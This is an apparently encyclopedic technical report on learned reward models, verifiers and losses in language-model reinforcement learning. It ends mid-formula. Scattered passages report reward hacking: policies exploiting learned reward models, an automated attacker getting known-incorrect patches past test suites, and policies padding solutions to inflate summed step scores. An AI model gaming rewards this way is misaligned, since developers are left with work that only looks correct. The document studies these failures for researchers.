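# Learned reward models in place of human and verifier labels in language model reinforcement learning

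## Where the reward comes from when a language model is trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model answers a question, some procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high rewards become more probable. Developers use this method to make chatbots more helpful and to improve models' reasoning in mathematics and programming.

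A language model can write millions of answers during training, and each one needs a reward. People can score some of them, and a program can score others by comparing them with an answer key or running tests. For the rest, developers can train a reward model, a second model that learns from existing scores to predict the score a person or checking program would give a new answer.

### The training loop

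Researchers call the model under training the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a question, including the reasoning and the final answer. In each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of questions, and the policy generates several rollouts for each one, sampling words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A scoring procedure then assigns each rollout a reward, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the rollouts that scored well more likely and the others less likely. The next step starts from the changed policy.

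*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and up to twice that late in training. During training, the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every rollout needed a reward quickly, because the policy could not be updated until the rollouts were scored.

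DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual choice before that, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect, and a rollout counts as good if it beats the estimate. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If a group contains G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

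A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

or, in words, how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for an arithmetic question and two of them reach the right answer. The two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the update raises the probability of each correct rollout with three times the weight it uses to lower the probability of each wrong one. If six of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +0.58 for a correct rollout and −1.73 for a wrong one, because the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute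 value.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, reports that such groups are common even when the scoring is perfect. It describes a GRPO variant called DAPO that filters these groups out, and another called Dr. GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation.

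Two further terms in the GRPO objective keep the policy from changing too abruptly. One clips the update once a rollout's probability has moved too far from its value when the policy generated it. The other penalizes the distance between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards within a group, so if a reward model scores all eight answers too high by the same amount, every advantage stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this suits reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers to the same question. However, when the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so if faulty reasoning ends in the right number, the update reinforces the faulty reasoning too.

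### Scores from people

A gold reward is a score from a source that the developers trust. For qualities such as helpfulness or a well-made summary, that source is a person. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI hired raters to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries. Raters spent thousands of hours on the 64,832 comparisons in the training set, and researchers spent further hours on instructions, questions and quality control. Even so, on a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with researchers only 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

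Those summaries were shorter than 48 tokens, while some of the rollouts in DeepSeek's run were thousands of tokens of mathematics. The run produced about eighty rollouts for every comparison in the OpenAI dataset, and a rater would have had to score each one before training could continue. Some tasks also have results that people cannot easily evaluate. Stiennon and colleagues single these out as a particular challenge, and more money for raters would not obviously help with them.

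Human comparisons also carry less information than they may seem to. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison can be wrong.

### Scores from verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that checks a rollout using an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker. For a mathematics question, it extracts the final answer, often from a box that the instructions ask for, and compares it with the key. For a programming task, it runs the program on test cases. Proof checkers such as Lean check whether a formal proof establishes the formal statement.

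*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The recipe kept the existing method of training against a reward model but replaced the reward model with a checking function. A rollout received a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. The training set held 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that a program could test. For the smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified rewards made the results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse.

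Such a check takes very little compute to run, but it takes work to prepare, because someone must first write a correct answer or an adequate set of tests for each question. For many tasks nobody can do this, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) names creative writing and open-ended dialogue as areas that the method does not yet reach.

Verifiers also make mistakes. They can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or fail to reward a right one, which is a false negative. If the key has "1/2" and the rollout ends in "0.5", a checker that compares strings of characters produces a false negative. A faulty program that passes every test in a thin test suite is a false positive. What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer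 reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of right ones, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Test suites tend instead to accept wrong answers. In one audit, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch, already known to be incorrect, that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of software-repair tasks. Because the tests decide the reward, a model can clearly earn reward for incorrect code, even if it cannot trick the compiler. This counts against the claim in *A Technical Survey* that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted) because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

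### Three jobs for a reward model

A reward model usually takes a question and a rollout as input and outputs a single number. Lambert describes the model as a proxy for the real objective. This report calls the model's output the predicted reward, to distinguish it from the gold reward it approximates. Reward models do three different jobs, which vary in whose score the model predicts and what information the model has.

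Reward models were first used in place of human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. A team of 40 contractors supplied the human data, which included rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored every rollout. People therefore judge a limited set of outputs once, and the reward model can score as many new ones as training requires.

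A language model can also supply the preferences instead of people. For its later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

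A reward model can replace the rule in a rule-based verifier while still receiving the reference answer, which makes it a model-based verifier. The model only has to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, which is much easier than judging whether, for example, an answer about contract law is correct. String matching is poor at this comparison. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tried this approach on college-level exam questions from medicine, law, economics and dozens of other subjects. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the rollout, and must output 1 for a match or 0 for none. The reward is either that output or the probability the model gives to 1.

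With GRPO, a policy trained on rule-based rewards answered 22.6% of the test questions correctly. Training on the reward model's yes-or-no verdicts raised this to 25.0%, and training on its probabilities raised it to 30.3%, so most of the gain came from graded scores and the rest from better matching of answers. The reward model learned from the verdicts of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the final test, so a policy that learned to benefit from the larger model's errors would look better than it was. However, Su and colleagues checked the larger model against GPT-4o and, on 500 examples, against human annotators, and found strong agreement with both. This kind of model-based verifier still needs a reference answer for every training question.

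The hardest job for a reward model is to score rollouts that have no reference answer. It must predict the reward a verifier would have given with an answer key, using only the question, the rollout and what it learned from other questions. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in mathematics, question answering and programming. Its label budget, the share of rollouts that receive a gold reward, was 20%. A reward model trained on labelled rollouts supplied the rewards for the other 80% by linking each new question to similar ones with known results. If such predictions are good enough, a developer with answers to a fifth of the questions can train on all of them. Otherwise, the policy learns from wrong rewards, and the developer has no answer key with which to detect the errors.

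Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, sometimes written for one particular question. A judge, usually a language model, scores the rollout on each criterion, and in the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of those scores (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). A rubric gives the judge more guidance than the question alone but less than a reference answer would.

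Judging by rubric can be cheap. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), 50 training steps with 32 prompts each and 8 rollouts per prompt cost about $12 in fees for the judge model, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout. That excludes the cost of the experts who selected the criteria, which averaged 7.44 per prompt. The policy's average score on held-out prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and the higher score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using those same prompts. Smaller judges have trouble applying complicated rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this by first training the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with the median score of several stronger models.

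### From human comparisons to verifiers and back

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI's work on summaries and then on InstructGPT established the reward model trained on human comparisons as the standard source of reward for language models. Mathematics at first followed the same pattern, and the original GRPO experiments of early 2024 still scored rollouts with a learned reward model. This changed with *Tulu 3* in November 2024 and *DeepSeek-R1* two months later. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that policies exploit them in long training runs and that retraining them is expensive and complicated. It kept them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought that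 almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might owe something to R1. By 2026 researchers were applying the method in medicine, law and open-ended writing, where rules for checking answers work badly or do not exist, and learned scorers came back as model-based verifiers, rubric judges and predictors of missing labels, although DeepSeek's objections to them still apply.

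## How a reward model learns to predict a score

Each example in a reward model's training data contains a question, one or more rollouts, and a label from the source the model will replace, such as a rater or an answer key. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a number instead of the next word. The model scores a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Lambert notes that most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

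The loss used to train a reward model has to match the type of label. A rater's preference between two answers provides different information from a program's check that a final answer is correct, so the resulting scores differ in meaning. The policy's training algorithm accepts either score as a reward, so a developer who overlooks the difference gets no warning.

### Comparisons between two answers

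Reward models for qualities such as helpfulness mostly learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark for the one the rater preferred. To turn these choices into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so developers let it output a score r and define the strength as e^r. The probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

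P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer the rater chose and 0.4 to the other. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. When the chosen answer leads by 4 points, that probability is below 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect.

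The gap between two answers' scores depends on how much raters agree. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.7, which happens at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A large gap therefore means that nearly all raters would choose the same answer, even if that answer is only slightly better. A trivial flaw that everyone notices will produce a larger gap than a serious error that most raters miss.

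Stiennon and colleagues used this loss to train seven reward models for summaries, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. They also tested reward models trained on Reddit posts by having them judge summaries of news articles. The one with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

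For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each question, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per question. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one question into the same update and averaging their losses. The model predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with one another (72.6%).

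Although the two figures match here, a reward model can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other. When two raters disagree, either may have departed from the majority, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would miss only when the one rater it is compared with departed from it. If raters agree 72.6% of the time, such a model would match individual raters between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs. InstructGPT's reward model was at the bottom of that range.

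A reward model learns its raters' preferences and sometimes exaggerates them. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, and their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of a separate group of human evaluators. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The model had evidently learned to treat length as a sign of quality and gave it too much weight. The preferences a reward model learns are also those of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and accuracy fell to 69.6%. The drop was small, but all five groups came from the same screened team of contractors, so the result gives little indication of how well the model would predict the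 preferences of people hired by different criteria.

Training on comparisons also doesn't determine where zero lies on the score scale. If the reward model gave two answers 101.2 and 100.4 instead of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference, the probability and the loss would all be the same. Since raters only compare answers to the same question, the model could even add a different constant for every question without changing the loss. Developers therefore set the zero themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers their raters had written. This fixes the average over all questions but not the constant for any single question.

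Adding a constant to the scores of all the rollouts for one question doesn't change the GRPO update, but the lack of a fixed zero in a reward model trained on comparisons still matters when every rollout is bad. If eight rollouts are all wrong, a verifier gives them the same score, and the question has no effect on the update. The reward model will still rank them, so the highest-scoring wrong answer will get a positive advantage and the policy will become more likely to produce it. A developer cannot prevent this by discarding answers below some score, because the same score can belong to a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another.

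### Right-or-wrong labels from a checker

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, got their labels from an answer key. They wanted to improve GPT-3 models on grade-school mathematics and built the GSM8K benchmark to do so. They briefly trained a model on the roughly 7,500 training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer. This gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. They then trained a second model to predict the mark from the problem and the solution. They called it a verifier, although it scores solutions without an answer key. Researchers now call such a model an outcome reward model.

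The usual loss for these labels is binary cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability that the rollout is correct, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, when the answer is right and −log 0.2, or 1.61, when it is wrong. A prediction of 0.99 on a wrong answer gives a loss of 4.61, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

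This loss trains the model to output the probability that a rollout is correct. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the rollouts in a large set, 70% of which are correct. It must give them all the same p, and the average loss, −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)], is lowest at p = 0.7. The average squared error, (p − y)², is also lowest there. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error by default and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The argument for p = 0.7 covers only the training data. New rollouts that score 0.7 may not be correct 70% of the time, so the model's calibration on them has to be checked separately.

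A probability of correctness has a fixed scale, unlike a comparison score, so a developer can treat every rollout scored below, say, 0.5 as wrong. Each label also requires only one answer to a question, rather than two. Lambert points out that some researchers also use the term "outcome reward model" for a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of right and wrong answers. Such a model's scores only rank answers, even though the labels came from an answer key.

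Cobbe and colleagues trained their model to predict, after every token of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. A prediction made halfway through estimates the chance that a solution with that beginning will reach the right answer. This task is harder, and the model learned more slowly than one that judged only finished solutions. But it overtook the simpler model, which soon began to overfit. The researchers suspected that predicting at every token pushed the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answers.

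With the full training set, the method improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. A 6-billion-parameter model that wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one its reward model ranked highest slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model answering once. With few training problems the method gave no benefit, apparently because the reward model memorised the correct answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A developer who has answers for only a fraction of the questions runs the same risk, and sampling more rollouts for those questions is unlikely to remove it, because each rollout adds another copy of the same answer.

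Labels based on the answer key also count a solution as correct when flawed reasoning reaches the right number, but the reward model does not always reproduce these false positives. Cobbe and colleagues selected one example in which the reward model gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. The low score was an error according to the labels, although a teacher would probably have agreed with it.

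### Labels for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a rollout, so its training data need a label for each step. The loss is the binary cross-entropy from above, summed over the steps. If the model gives three steps the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the labels are right, right and wrong, the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, for a total of 0.69. To get one score for the whole solution, developers often take the lowest step score, here 0.3, on the reasoning that one bad step is enough to spoil a solution.

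Lambert takes his version of this loss from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on steps of mathematical solutions. Each label marks the step itself as correct, neutral or incorrect, regardless of whether the solution is on its way to the right answer. When used to choose among many sampled solutions, the resulting reward model picked a correct one for 78% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K, and did significantly better than an outcome reward model. The dataset, PRM800K, is still widely used, but collecting it took so much human work that *StepWiser* (2025) calls the approach generally infeasible for larger and harder sets of problems.

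*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human annotators with sampling. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step and finishes it several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. If five out of eight end correctly, the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. Because the labels depend only on whether the final answers match the key, one answer per problem is enough to label every step of every solution. With eight continuations per step, Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

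A reward model trained on such labels predicts the chance of later success, which depends on the completer, the model that continues the solution. A strong completer may correct an arithmetic slip, so that the faulty step is labeled good, while a weak one may fail to finish a solution that has been correct so far, so that a sound step is labeled bad. With hard labels, a faulty step is more likely to be labeled good as the number of continuations grows. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight.

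Wang and colleagues observed this effect when they checked their labels against 160 hand-annotated steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still used hard labels for the main dataset because these were simpler to train on, and reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The main dataset also used eight continuations and a 7-billion-parameter completer, so the 86% figure probably overstates the accuracy of its labels.

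Even noisy step labels were useful as rewards. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO. With a process reward model, which scored each step, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, which scored only the finished solution, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. An example from a Hungarian school examination illustrates a possible reason for the advantage. The outcome reward model gave 0.84 to a solution that added six terms incorrectly and 0.73 to one that reached the right answer. The process reward model gave the wrong solution's opening step 0.99, the faulty sum 0.53 and later steps that depended on it 0.38.

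The evidence on whether automatic labels can match human ones is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels produced a better reward model for MATH than the human labels in PRM800K did. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three reward models on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistakes in solutions. The model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples did best, one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a language model came second, and one trained on labels from sampled continuations came last, although it had the most data. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different skills. Wang and colleagues measured how often the reward model picked a solution with the right final answer, and labels derived from final answers suit that task. ProcessBench requires the model to locate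 the error, and those labels are poorly suited to this because they can mark a wrong step as correct when the completer recovers from the mistake.

Sampling also takes many times as much compute as writing the original solution, because a solution of ten steps needs about eighty continuations. *SCAN* (2025) identifies this heavy use of compute and the noise as the method's two main problems. Still, sampling may be the only option when a model acts as an agent, for instance by using software over many steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action in such tasks is correct, so developers have to estimate this from how the whole attempt turns out.

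### Labels from a stronger language model

A developer with neither raters nor a reliable checking program can get labels from a larger language model, called the teacher. The teacher can compare two answers, label a single answer right or wrong, or look for the first bad step, so the losses are the same as before. The smaller model learns to predict the teacher's labels.

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce the judgments of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They collected 160,000 judgments by running reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with four rollouts each, while the larger model judged whether each rollout matched the reference answer. They trained a small model because the larger one takes much more compute to run on every rollout, and an off-the-shelf small model gave worse results. In their mathematics experiments, a policy rewarded by the off-the-shelf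 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.8%, compared with 62.7% for one rewarded by the 72-billion-parameter model.

A score of 0.8 from such a reward model means that the teacher would probably approve the rollout. The score is also the probability that the rollout is correct only to the extent that the teacher is right. Random mistakes by the teacher do limited harm. If the teacher gives the wrong verdict on one rollout in ten, regardless of content, the best possible prediction falls from 1 to 0.9 for a correct rollout and rises from 0 to 0.1 for a wrong one, so correct rollouts still rank above wrong ones. Systematic mistakes are worse because the reward model learns their pattern as if it were part of being correct, and more labels from the same teacher reinforce that pattern.

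Some of these patterns are well known. In a widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces, developers instruct language model judges to ignore the order of the answers, their length, and the names of the assistants that wrote them, which suggests that these details can otherwise affect the judgments.

Some developers divide the labeling between people and models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI preferences in chatbot training to a 2022 assistant whose reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from human ones. Human labels are still in use, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists HelpSteer3, a recent set of human-annotated preferences, among current resources for training general reward models.

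### Graded scores

Some labels are grades, such as a rating from 1 to 5, rather than choices or verdicts. The straightforward way to learn from them is regression. The model outputs a number on the same scale, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the label. If the rating is 4 and the prediction is 3.4, the loss is 0.6², or 0.36. PPO's value model learns in a similar way, by regression on the rewards that rollouts later received.

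The prediction that minimises squared error is the average label. If half of the raters give an answer 5 and half give it 1, the model should predict 3, the same score as for an answer that everyone rates 3. Graded scores have a fixed scale, which comparisons lack, but that scale has a maximum. In the evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues, raters gave the best policy's summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time. A regression model trained on those marks would have no basis for ranking the top-marked summaries against each other, although a rater shown two of them side by side could still prefer one.

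Most developers who collect ratings convert them into comparisons, according to Lambert, and so discard the information about how far apart two answers were. Meta tried to keep it when training Llama 2, by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the margin is the difference between ratings of 5 and 2, then m = 3. With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss rises from 0.37 to −log σ(−2.2), or about 2.31, and it becomes small only when the gap between the scores is well above 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale. A reward model can also learn to predict several ratings at once. Zhong and colleagues describe reward models that output separate scores for different objectives, in one case with an additional component that weights the objectives according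 to the task.

### Whose rollouts the model should learn from

All of these losses are averages over the training rollouts, so a reward model can lower them with any rule that works on those rollouts, whether or not the rule has to do with quality. If the wrong solutions in the training data tend to be short, a reward model can do well by measuring length, but it will then fail on a policy that writes long wrong solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that their reward models stayed effective even when they were much smaller than the model whose solutions they scored, which suggested to them that the reward models often relied on coarse heuristics to tell apart the solutions of one particular model. The training rollouts should therefore come from the policy that the reward model will later score, or from a very similar one.

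Cobbe and colleagues found that a reward model did slightly better when it started as a copy of the model that wrote the solutions than when it started from the original GPT-3, presumably because the copy had already learned that style of solution. They stopped training the solution-writing model after two passes through the data because its solutions became less varied after that, and a reward model needs a good mixture of right and wrong attempts to learn from.

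A mismatch between the solutions used for training and those being scored may also explain why PRM800K did poorly for Wang and colleagues. Its human labels are for solutions written by GPT-4, but they used the reward model trained on those labels to score solutions by much weaker open models, which presumably make different mistakes. However, their own dataset was also four times as large as PRM800K, and they did not test the two explanations separately.

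Matching the reward model to the initial policy is not enough, because reinforcement learning changes the policy. Before PPO, using the process reward model to choose among 256 of Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote over the final answers. After PPO, the reward model gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy. PPO had also trained the policy to produce solutions that the reward model scored highly, so the policy's remaining errors may have been the ones that the reward model was worst at detecting.

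One defence is to penalise the policy for moving far from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues did this partly to stop the policy from writing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on. Another defence is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues did this in rounds, sending raters summaries from several sources, including the current policy, then retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

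Labels that need no human are easier to refresh. Su and colleagues saved the rollouts of a policy as it improved, and argued that the range of ability and untidy formatting in them would make the reward model more robust. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method called PRIME, which updates the reward model on the policy's rollouts during training. PRIME derives step rewards from right-or-wrong labels on final answers, so it needs no step labels, but someone still has to supply the correct answers.

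## Reward models that read the text of an answer

Reward models trained on the same labels can work differently. One may output a number directly, another may write a verdict in words, and a third may compare the probabilities that two language models assign to the rollout. The design affects how much computation each score takes and which mistakes the reward model makes. Developers also have to decide whether to show the reward model a reference answer.

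### A single number

A scalar reward model processes the question and the complete rollout in one pass. At the last token, the network computes a list of numbers, h, that represents the whole text, and the added final layer converts h into a score, w·h + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b along with the rest of the network. Developers use the score directly if the labels were comparisons, and apply the function σ to it to get a probability if the labels were right-or-wrong marks.

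This design takes little compute. A policy needs 2,000 successive passes to generate a 2,000-token rollout, while the reward model scores it in one. The drawback is that the reward model must produce its score within that pass, so it cannot redo a calculation or try a second method first.

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues compared scalar reward models with judges that reason in writing before giving each score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check with rules, and gave the reward models no reference answers. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2% on five sets of competition problems. Training with each of three ready-made scalar reward models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, brought the average to 29.8%, 36.0% and 36.1%. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, it reached 38.8%. Since this judge was also ready-made and much smaller than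 the scalar models, the written reasoning probably made the difference. Written reasoning does not help every judge, however. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, the policy reached only 35.7%.

The scalar model that produced 36.0% was the best public one on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer from a fixed collection. A developer who chose a reward model by that ranking would have gained less than one percentage point.

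### A written verdict

A generative verifier is a language model that receives the question and the rollout, with an instruction such as "Is this answer correct? Reply yes or no." The simplest reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This discards information, because before a language model writes a word it computes a probability for every word it could write. A soft reward uses those probabilities:

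reward = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Computing it takes a single pass, so a generative verifier used this way needs about as much compute as a scalar model of the same size.

Soft rewards can separate rollouts that receive the same verdict, but GRPO can magnify meaningless differences. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong and score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so the rollout that scored 0.03 gets an advantage of +1.41, nearly as large as the advantage of a correct rollout in an ordinary group.

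A generative verifier can also write its reasoning before it scores an answer, but generating that text for every rollout takes far more compute. To train such a judge, Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, mark each one right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-32B as the judge by reinforcement learning on 18,774 examples, with a reward of 1 when its score matched the mark. Its accuracy on held-out rollouts rose from 70.3% to 81.1%. The policy trained with it reached 43.4%, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained with the untrained judge. Training the judge used 128 high-end processors, twice as many as training the policy.

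The same recipe barely improved a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 56.6% to 56.9%. The policy did slightly worse with the trained judge (37.8%) than with the untrained one (38.8%). The source of the training rollouts also mattered. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on rollouts from other models, it became better at judging those rollouts, but the policy did not benefit.

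For open-ended requests, which have no right answer, the judge compared rollouts in pairs. Comparing all pairs among eight rollouts in both orders takes 56 judgments per question, while comparing every rollout with one randomly chosen rollout takes 14 and scoring each rollout separately takes eight. With all pairs compared, Qwen3-1.7B judging its own rollouts won 8.5% of contests on the hard prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark, against 6.0% for the better of two scalar models. In creative writing, a scalar model did slightly better, at 15.8% against 14.7%, so the advantage of written reasoning is less clear for tasks that require little reasoning.

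### Scores for steps and tokens during training

A process reward model also usually processes the rollout in one pass, but it outputs a score at the end of every step. In training, the algorithm has to turn these scores into an advantage for each token. The standard method credits a token with the sum of all the scores from that point on, often giving later ones less weight. But if every step that looks sound scores 0.9, ten such steps add up to twice as much as five, so the policy gains by padding its solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that summing also accumulates the reward model's errors and lets a policy exploit steps that wrongly score high. To limit this effect, a method called PURE transforms the step scores before using them.

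Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, identify further obstacles. Reasoning does not divide naturally into steps, and a wrong step can be useful if it rules out a dead end. Keeping the reward model up to date would also require new step labels throughout training. Their method, PRIME, instead uses an implicit reward, which comes from the probabilities of two language models. One is the reward model, π_φ, and the other is a fixed reference model, π_ref. The reward for token y_t is

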